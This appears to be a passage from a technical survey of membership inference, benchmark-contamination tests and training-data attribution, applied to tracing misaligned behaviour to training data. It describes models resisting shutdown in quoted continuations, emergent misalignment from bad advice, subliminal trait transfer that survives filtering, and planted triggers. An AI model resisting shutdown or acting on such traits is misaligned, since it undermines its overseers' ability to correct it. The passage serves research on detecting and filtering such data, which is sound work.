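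The obvious substitute is to measure how often the attack flags texts that the developer can't have used. Texts written after the model's training differ in date from those it trained on, as WikiMIA's did. Zhang and colleagues object even to using unpublished drafts of the same article, because publication changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the "Harry Potter" version a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages about him.

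I find no good answer to this for ordinary text from a secretive developer.

Banaei and colleagues could estimate their error rates only because the Allen Institute had published its training data. When a developer does that, there is little need to use losses to work out what a model was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues see three ways out. The most rigorous is a random canary, a meaningless string that the owner picks at random from a large set and hides in the text before publishing it. Later, the owner ranks the model's loss on the real string among its losses on the alternatives. If the model never trained on the string, the real one is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so:

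false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Here N is the number of possible strings, and the owner claims a match only if the real string is among the k with the lowest loss. With a random nine-digit number, N is a billion, so setting k to ten million keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1%. This limit holds whatever the rest of the training data contained, provided nobody has copied or discussed the string elsewhere. A failed test proves little, because the developer may have stripped out hidden text or the model may not have memorised it.

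The second option is a watermark, which spreads a random signal through the whole text by slightly favouring certain words. The third is extraction, where a short prompt makes the model reproduce a passage so long and distinctive that chance is not a plausible explanation. Of the three, only extraction works for text already published without a mark, but models don't memorise most training texts well enough for it to work.

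### Has the model seen the test?

A benchmark may already contain the randomness that a canary needs, in the order of its questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the fact that the order is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should then have no reason to find the published order likelier than any other, whereas a model that trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which. The examiner computes the log-probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in many random orders, and then calculates:

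p = (1 + number of shuffles likelier than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 random shuffles, p = 1/100 = 0.01. Without contamination, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would come first 1% of the time. If three shuffles had a higher probability than the published order, p would be 0.04.

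The smallest possible p-value shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, but very strong evidence would take billions of shuffles. So Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into blocks and shuffle the questions within each one. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. They checked the method on a model with 1.4 billion weights that they trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of which had about 1,000 questions. The p-values were close to zero for test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and the method sometimes detected test sets that appeared only twice.

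Oren and colleagues found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same test to models with about 7 billion weights and flagged all but one at the 0.001 level. Those models may be contaminated, but the test is only valid if the published order is arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file lists them together, its order is easier to predict than a random one, even for a model that has never seen it.

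The order test can give strong evidence that a model was trained on a safety test's whole question set, but none about a single question. One of Oren and colleagues' ten planted sets came from TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the method can work on this kind of test. It doesn't suit simulated workplaces or hacking challenges, which have no long list of questions in a fixed order. It also misses training on shuffled or paraphrased questions. And it requires the model's log-probability for text the examiner supplies, which few commercial services still provide. Anyone writing a new safety test could also add a random canary, but checking for it would require the same log-probability access.

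Detecting contamination doesn't reveal what the score would have been without it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately train on some test questions at known rates. They can then use those questions to measure how memorisation affects the answers, and correct the overall score. In simulations with pairs of models, one contaminated and one clean, this worked better than leaving the score uncorrected. But it needs the developer's cooperation from the start, and a developer willing to do this could also try harder to keep the test out of the data.

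### Did the developer remove the dangerous material?

Some developers filter hazardous texts, such as instructions for growing pathogens, out of the training data. Others try to remove what a trained model has learned from them, which is called unlearning. Membership inference might be a way to check both, but the evidence is indirect because none of the experiments described here used hazardous texts.

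For a single document, a negative result is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. On CheckMIABench, attacks without a reference model scored no better than guessing on texts that were certainly in the training data. A positive result may be a false alarm, because training on permitted biology papers can raise the likelihood of a forbidden one, just as training on arXiv papers raised the likelihood of other arXiv papers. A developer could run a more reliable test with a few dozen removed documents, similar documents that it had never collected and a closely matched reference model. It could run this test even after fine-tuning, because in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the average effect remained after the full process that turns OLMo 2 into a chat model. An outside auditor would need the developer to supply nearly all of this material.

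Das and colleagues say membership inference is commonly used to audit unlearning, but their results imply that success on the usual benchmarks is no reason to trust such audits. Models also forget during ordinary training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. An auditor therefore has to show that the targeted texts faded more than similar texts that nobody tried to remove.

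A whole-document score can also obscure the parts that matter. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, score each token separately by comparing the target model's probabilities with those of reference models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts with labelled private details. The highest overall scores came mostly from ordinary words, and overall scores were only weakly related to the scores of the private tokens. The same might apply to a laboratory protocol, where most of the danger could come from a few temperatures and quantities.

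The safety question is usually whether a model knows certain facts, and it could have learned them from other texts even if a given document wasn't in its training data. Membership inference also can't measure how strongly a document shaped the model's behaviour, which is the subject of data attribution.

### Is the developer's account of its data true?

An auditor might want to check a developer's whole description of its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made an early proposal for this. The developer gives a trusted verifier a training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the training code and checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier then looks for signs that each stretch of data really produced the next checkpoint. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the team defines memorisation as:

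M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts under W − loss on d under W

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, M was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text, and then declined. Banaei and colleagues later saw the same rise and decline in OLMo 2. A verifier who has the intermediate checkpoints can therefore use evidence that is weaker in the finished model.

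The verifier can use the same idea to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rises between two checkpoints for held-out texts, and finds the value that 10% of these rises fall below. For texts the model trained on, the rise should seldom fall below that value. If it does for 3% of the claimed texts, the developer skipped at most about 30% of them, since 10% of skipped texts should fall below it. The verifier can also repeat suspicious stretches of training and compare the resulting weights. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

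This method checks large parts of a dataset, and Choi and colleagues accept that it will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. That is a serious gap for safety, because a dangerous collection can be a tiny share of the data. A thousandth of a trillion-token dataset is still a billion tokens. A verifier could test for a particular collection by using the checkpoints as close reference models and comparing the collection with matched texts, but would first have to suspect that collection.

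## How is a behaviour traced to training examples?

Data attribution tries to measure how much a training example changes what a model later does. An example may make no noticeable difference. The basic question is what the model would do if its developer had left the example out and otherwise trained the model in the same way. The answer has to be a number, so researchers usually pick an output-level statistic, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. They call this prompt and answer the query.

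The direct approach is to retrain the model without the example and see whether the behaviour changes. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples and each run takes an hour, leaving out each example in turn would take more than 11 years of computing. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, a single run can cost millions of dollars and there may be billions of examples. Most attribution methods are therefore meant to predict the result of retraining without doing it.

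### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a single data point can distort an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The method changes an example's share of the training loss very slightly, rather than removing the example, and calculates how the trained model would respond.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the standard derivation. Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples when the model has weights θ, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on one example, z. Add a small multiple, ε, of that example's loss:

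θ(ε) = the weights that minimise J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, these are the original weights. At ε = −1/n, the added term cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to leaving it out. The rest takes four steps, in which ∇ stands for the gradient:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. This gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0.
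3. Solve for the rate at which the weights respond: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).
4. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour, f, to find the rate at which the behaviour responds:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes, so the table describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The less the loss curves in a direction, the further the weights have to move that way to balance the extra gradient from z. Multiplying the influence by −1/n gives the predicted effect of leaving z out.

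Estimating a mean is the smallest useful example. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a data point x is (θ − x)²/2. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient of the average loss is θ − 4, which rises by one when θ does. If the behaviour is θ itself, its gradient is also 1, and the influence of 10 is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Removing 10 means setting ε to −1/4, so the predicted change is −1.5 and the predicted estimate is 2.5. Retraining without 10 would actually give 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

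The formula predicts the right direction of change but only three-quarters of its size. The exact solution, θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0. Removing 10 takes away a quarter of the curvature as well as the pull towards 10, so θ moves further than it would with the original Hessian. The error grows with the share of the data removed. Removing one point from a million would make the prediction only one part in a million too small, but removing a fifth of the points at once would make the predicted change in the mean 20% too small.

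Adding up individual effects can also fail when examples duplicate each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a behaviour that appears only if the training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. With all four groups present, removing any one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. Such duplication is common in web data, where a model may learn the same thing from thousands of pages.

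### Affordable approximations

The formula takes a lot of computation to apply to language models. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also needs a gradient for every candidate training example, and calculating these for a whole pretraining dataset takes about as much computation as pretraining.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion weights. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It replaces the Hessian with a similar table, computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its weights. It also ignores all interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs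 are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds its estimate from two tables of a million entries each, then corrects the amount of curvature along the directions that these tables define.

The method therefore misses any influence that depends on the interactions it ignores. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and used only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights. To limit the number of gradients, they sometimes considered only the 10,000 training texts whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's. At other times they compressed the query gradients so that one pass over the data could handle dozens of queries. Either way, they could search only part of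 the pretraining data.

Gradient similarity takes less compute because it drops the Hessian. A training step on an example changes the loss on the query by roughly minus the step size times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training, but many later versions use only the final weights. Without the Hessian, a weight in a steep direction counts as much as one in a flat direction, although the first might barely move in response to the example. Unusual texts with very large gradients can also dominate the ranking. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) describes this problem as especially severe in language models, because a text's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. Scaling every gradient to the same length reduces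 this problem.

TRAK, published by Sung Min Park and colleagues in 2023, keeps a curvature correction but first shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This can reduce billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix for these smaller gradients is then small enough to invert. The random projection adds noise, but averaging the results over several trained models reduces it.

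Datamodels do some of the retraining instead of using gradients and Hessians. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's behaviour. They then fit a linear regression with one input per training example, set to 1 if the model trained on that example and 0 if it didn't. Each coefficient estimates one example's effect. Of these methods, this one comes closest to answering the original question, but it takes a great many training runs and still assumes that the examples' effects add up.

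*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead treats the whole of training as one long calculation. Each update turns the current weights and a batch of data into new weights, so the chain rule can be applied backwards through every update, from the final behaviour to how much each example counted in the loss. This gives the exact derivative for that training run, without assuming that training reached a minimum or inverting the Hessian. The method requires the full training procedure, and some procedures must be changed so that small changes in the data have smooth effects. SOURCE, a related method that needs less computation, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Bayesian influence functions also avoid inverting the Hessian, by measuring how losses vary together near the trained weights.

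### How accurate are the estimates?

Researchers usually compare these methods by their linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the behaviour.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted behaviour and by actual behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

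A score of 1 means the method put every subset in the right order, and a score of 0 means it did no better than guessing. Only the order matters, so a method can score well even if its predictions are much too large or small.

In *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models. One of the methods, TrackStar, combines compressed gradients with an estimate of curvature.

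| Method | LDS | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, for every query |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | Curvature estimates at several checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | One curvature estimate, plus a gradient for every training example |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | As for EK-FAC, but with small gradients that can be stored and reused |

A correlation of 0.257 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the rankings. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a larger model, Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 with 1% of the data removed, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell when more of the data was removed, up to 20%, as one would expect from the example of the mean.

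MAGIC is accurate but hard to use at scale, because each query needs its own pass back through training. A hundred queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, whereas extra queries add little compute to EK-FAC or TRAK. MAGIC is still practical for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-weight model they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, using a set of biosecurity questions as the query. They then retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that ranked highest. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same number of tokens at random. For larger models, methods that need less compute are the realistic option. On one machine with eight A100 processors, the library could run EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion weights and plain gradient similarity on models with up to 72 billion.

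### STRIDE and bidirectional gradient optimisation

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid the cost of computing a gradient for every training example. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, work with subsets of the data instead:

1. Assign each training example to several random, overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small correction to the model's logits that improves its predictions on that subset and leaves its other predictions roughly unchanged.
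3. Apply each correction to the query and record how much the loss changes.
4. Find a set of example scores, most of them zero, that best explains all these changes.

The largest case had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million examples, so many different sets of scores would fit the measurements. The method can pick out the right one only if few examples matter to any one query. Dagli and colleagues found this pattern in their own data, whereas Grosse and colleagues found that influence had a heavy tail but was spread over many texts. The link to retraining is also less direct than the description of STRIDE suggests. The corrections are meant to imitate models trained on each subset, but Dagli and colleagues learn them without training any such models.

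STRIDE computes its corrections from the model's activations, but it measures changes in loss and does not interpret the activations, so it just barely counts as an output-level method.

On four pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE had an LDS of 0.158 to 0.179. LoGRA, a method that uses compressed gradients, scored 0.113 to 0.127. These scores are poor in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA. GTE, a standard text-similarity model, does not use the model under study, yet it scored 0.128 on the largest model, above LoGRA's 0.114, and took three hours. On models fine-tuned on four other datasets, STRIDE scored 0.16 to 0.40 and TracIn 0.09 to 0.15.

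Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question by asking how training the model on its generated text would change its loss on the training examples. They make two copies of the trained model, one with ten small steps that lower the loss on the generated text and another with ten steps that raise it. They measure every training example's loss under both copies and rank the examples by the size of the difference.

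The influence formula partly justifies this reversal. If the behaviour is the loss on the query, swapping the query and the training example leaves the result unchanged, because the Hessian is symmetric. The method needs no gradients for individual training examples during the search, but each query takes two passes over the training data. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, it mixes examples that made the output more likely with examples that made it less likely.

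Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small GPT-2-style models by taking one training step on the top-ranked examples and measuring the relative change in the output's probability. On a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, training on the method's top 20 examples changed the probability by 77%, compared with 68% for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and 10% for TrackStar. On a model trained on literary texts, the figures were 471%, 104% and 61%. This test may favour their method, which also works by taking training steps and measuring the effect. For four literary outputs, they also retrained without the top-ranked examples, and removing those chosen by their method raised the loss most.

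### Networks are not at a unique minimum

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one, but neither is true of a language model. Developers stop before the loss reaches its lowest point, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Suppose that a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, a and b, and that the best sum is 4. Then 1 and 3 are as good as 2 and 2. The loss is flat along the line of such pairs, so the Hessian has no inverse.

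The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the inverse exist and favours solutions close to the current weights. The choice of constant matters, and Deng and colleagues point out that it is hard to tune without knowing the right answers. Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the damped formula approximates the effect of continuing training from the current weights with more or less emphasis on one example and a penalty for changing other predictions or moving the weights far.

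That information is still useful, but it describes small adjustments to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues accept that their method would probably miss larger changes, such as the formation of complex circuits during training. They tested how well EK-FAC estimates the effects of small adjustments, but not how well those estimates match the results of retraining.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger defence of influence functions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, differentiating through every training step converges to influence functions as training gets longer. The proof does not require a single minimum. This result helps explain why influence functions work at all on neural networks, but in practice the two approaches can perform very differently, as the scores of EK-FAC and MAGIC on GPT-2 show.

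### Retraining is noisy

Developers usually start training from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. If a model trained without a particular example behaves differently, the difference may be due to chance. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) warn that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. They propose measuring influence with a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness, and they can estimate the result from a single training run.

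Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the whole range of models that retraining might produce. In one small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree with each other much more. An estimate of the average effect would have missed most of what the removal did.

In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of examples can change the result. This suits an investigator who wants to know why a particular deployed model gave a dangerous answer. A developer deciding what to filter out before the next training run needs an average over possible runs, which MAGIC can provide if someone repeats it with different starting weights and data orders.

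Chance differences between the retrained models also limit the LDS that any method can reach. But they can't explain all the low scores, because EK-FAC and TRAK scored below 0.4 even with the randomness fixed.

### Influence or shared words?

Dagli and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued defiantly. STRIDE ranked a legal brief about federal contractors during a US government shutdown as the most influential text. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the brief made the continuation more likely or ranked highly just because it contains the word "shutdown".

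Grosse and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, all 20 of the most influential texts shared short strings of tokens with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-weight model, the top texts included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Influence dropped to almost nothing when the key phrases appeared in reverse order, so word overlap can't be the whole explanation even for shared phrases.

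In earlier studies of factual questions, BM25 was better than the gradient methods TracIn and TrackStar at finding training texts that stated the answer. But the texts that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that taught it to the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature or fact from a dataset, then trained one model on the full data and another on the rest. If only the first model had learned the feature or fact, they knew the removed sentences had taught it. The examples that the attribution methods ranked highly were relevant on average, but many lacked the feature or fact itself, and the proportion varied with the subject, model size and method.

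Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that TRAK and EK-FAC became less accurate when more documents taught the same function. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented functions, so that only each function's own documents could have taught it the answers. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when each function had one document, but when each had 50, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's accuracy almost to zero. BM25 stayed accurate, helped by the functions' unusual names.

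The trouble came partly from the loss. For a token to which the model gives probability p:

gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The negative log-odds is −log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives a token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the token that states it a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, and that token adds very little to the document's score. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents, these two changes raised the accuracy of plain gradient similarity from 1% to 100%.

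The fix also improved results in retraining tests on a separate benchmark of real facts, although there the change of loss mattered much more than the choice of tokens. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy dropped by 40%, compared with 8% before the fix. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46%. Influence estimates are therefore weak partly because of how researchers have calculated them.

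Dagli and colleagues used leaked test questions to check for word matching without retraining. They fine-tuned models on text that contained copies of mathematics problems, only some of which the models memorised. AirRep, a method that compares learned representations of texts, found 90% of the memorised copies and 94% of the others. A method that measured the effect of training should have found the memorised copies more easily, so AirRep was mostly matching identical text.

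## Can attribution find the data that causes misbehaviour?

A developer who wants to use attribution for safety can test it directly: remove the training examples that a method ranks highest for some misbehaviour, retrain the model and see whether it behaves better. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment. They used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, and trained on 5,900 examples from each. All the examples were bad, so the experiment tested whether some did more damage than others:

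1. Fine-tune the open model OLMo 3 7B on one of the datasets.
2. Ask it 44 general questions ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counts as misaligned.
3. Subtract each question's average score from the scores of its ten answers, and use the results to weight the gradients of those answers. The combined gradient then contrasts bad answers with better answers to the same question, which cancels out features they share, such as being in English.
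4. Compare this gradient with the gradient of every training example, using either EK-FAC or plain cosine similarity.
5. Remove the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and retrain with 12 different seeds, to average out the noise in retraining.

After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential cut the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Plain gradient similarity worked nearly as well. The increase to almost 55% is odd, because the model had trained on fewer bad examples. Perhaps the milder advice had been diluting the effect of the rest, although training on it alone still produced a misaligned model.

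A fall of five points would not make this model safe. Filtering has so little effect because a few examples are enough to cause misalignment. Training on only 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced between 20% and 60% misaligned answers, depending on which 5% the team chose. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the team split the data into tenths and trained a model on each, more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers within the narrow subject, from about 95% to just under 80%.

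### Why do some examples matter more?

Paulo and colleagues could not explain the differences. An example's length and loss predicted little. They had a language model grade the advice on five qualities, including wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. One of the most influential examples advised someone to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Most people could guess which of these is worse, but judging the advice by reading it apparently isn't enough to predict how all 5,900 examples rank by influence.

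*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports experiments in which misalignment also appeared more readily when the training and test prompts had a similar underlying structure, and when the prompts left more room for a coherent harmful answer.

The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. When the team filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was usually weaker than with OLMo's own scores. A developer therefore can't rely on computing the scores once on a small model and reusing them for other models, and there is probably no single list of the most dangerous examples that applies to every model.

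### Would reading the text work as well?

Attribution is worth the compute only if it finds something that a method needing less compute would miss. Paulo and colleagues compared it with WildGuard, a classifier that labels prompts and answers as harmful or not. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the log-probabilities behind its labels. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the least harmful 20% raised misalignment only to about 47%. Attribution was clearly better at identifying which of the bad advice was worse.

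WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly in an equal mixture of the two, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The paper says both that WildGuard was as effective as EK-FAC at changing the misalignment rate and that EK-FAC filtered the data better. The detailed results partly support each claim. Training only on the fifth of the data that either method ranked safest produced no misalignment. When the team instead removed the fifth ranked worst, EK-FAC led to slightly less misalignment, even though WildGuard had removed more of the bad advice. But this test gave WildGuard little chance to benefit from its accuracy, because half the data was bad and removing a fifth of the data left most of the bad advice in place.

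In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest, which was half the data, and retrained on the rest.

| Method of choosing documents | Bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
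| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Activation probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading the text | 5,837 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC did barely better than random removal, and with 800 answers per model the difference could be chance. It left 1,751 bad documents in the data, more than enough to cause misalignment if 300 can be. However, the method based on shifts in activations left even more and still halved the misalignment, so EK-FAC also seems to have missed the documents that mattered most. Paulo and colleagues may have had more success with EK-FAC because they contrasted good and bad answers.

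Both experiments involved planted data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, investigates a flaw that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retrained the model. Ranking the pairs with an activation probe reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than ranking them with a gradient method or a language-model judge, although both of these did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs. The probe cost about $30, the gradient method $320 and the judge $500. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request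 and the rejected one refused, so a careful reader could have spotted the cause here too.

On this evidence, a developer who suspects that training data contains visibly harmful examples should first use a language model to screen it. Attribution is more useful for ranking examples that are all bad, or for finding a cause that isn't visible in the text.

### Attribution to an internal direction

The probes in these comparisons use activations, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines them with influence functions. The method is meant to solve the problem that a single answer, used as the query, contains much besides the behaviour of interest. For example, one misaligned model's advice on revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Influence functions traced the answer mainly to training data on topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

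Concept Influence keeps the influence formula but replaces the behaviour, f, with:

f(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the vector of activations at one layer when the model processes the text x, and v is a direction that researchers have linked to a trait such as "evil". For the revenge answer, this method found training data about crime, slavery and conspiracy theories. But it includes a white-box step, because someone has to find v and decide what it means, and the quality of the results depends on that interpretation.

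Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on two models with four datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems, each half harmless and half bad. They judged accuracy by filtering the data and retraining. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on both traits they measured, evil and sycophancy. In a toy test on a 33-million-weight model with a planted trigger, it ranked the responsible examples with an average precision of about 0.95, where random ranking would score 0.5.

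Concept Influence is no faster than influence functions. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. Vector Filter, a rough approximation, was more than 20 times faster, at 57 seconds. It drops the gradients and the Hessian and calculates only v · a for each training example.

Vector Filter measures whether an example resembles the trait, not what training on it would do. It worked well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour under test, as with bad medical advice. It sometimes failed completely on the flawed mathematics solutions, which made models more "evil" without looking evil. Concept Influence worked better under this distribution shift. But Vector Filter gave the best results on ordinary chat data with a small share of toxic content. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest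 matched the full dataset's score for following instructions and gave an evil score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with about 2.3 for the full dataset.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the origins of such directions. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn bad characters from human writing, but finding matching documents doesn't prove that they caused the directions.

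### Data that looks innocent

Reading the training data won't reveal the cause of misbehaviour if nothing in the data looks suspicious. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes acquires the obsession. One student, asked for its favourite animal, answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

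Misalignment can also survive filtering based on the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes three student models that learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on answers the students had written themselves. A language-model judge removed every answer it considered misaligned before the student could learn from it. The students still became misaligned, at rates of about 34% to 40%, almost the same as without the filter.

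Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested attribution on number sequences, using three models with three favourite animals each. They compared EK-FAC and two versions of gradient similarity with divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These tokens make up about 10% of the data, and masking them prevents most of the transfer. However, finding them requires several alternative teachers, which an outside investigator is unlikely to have.

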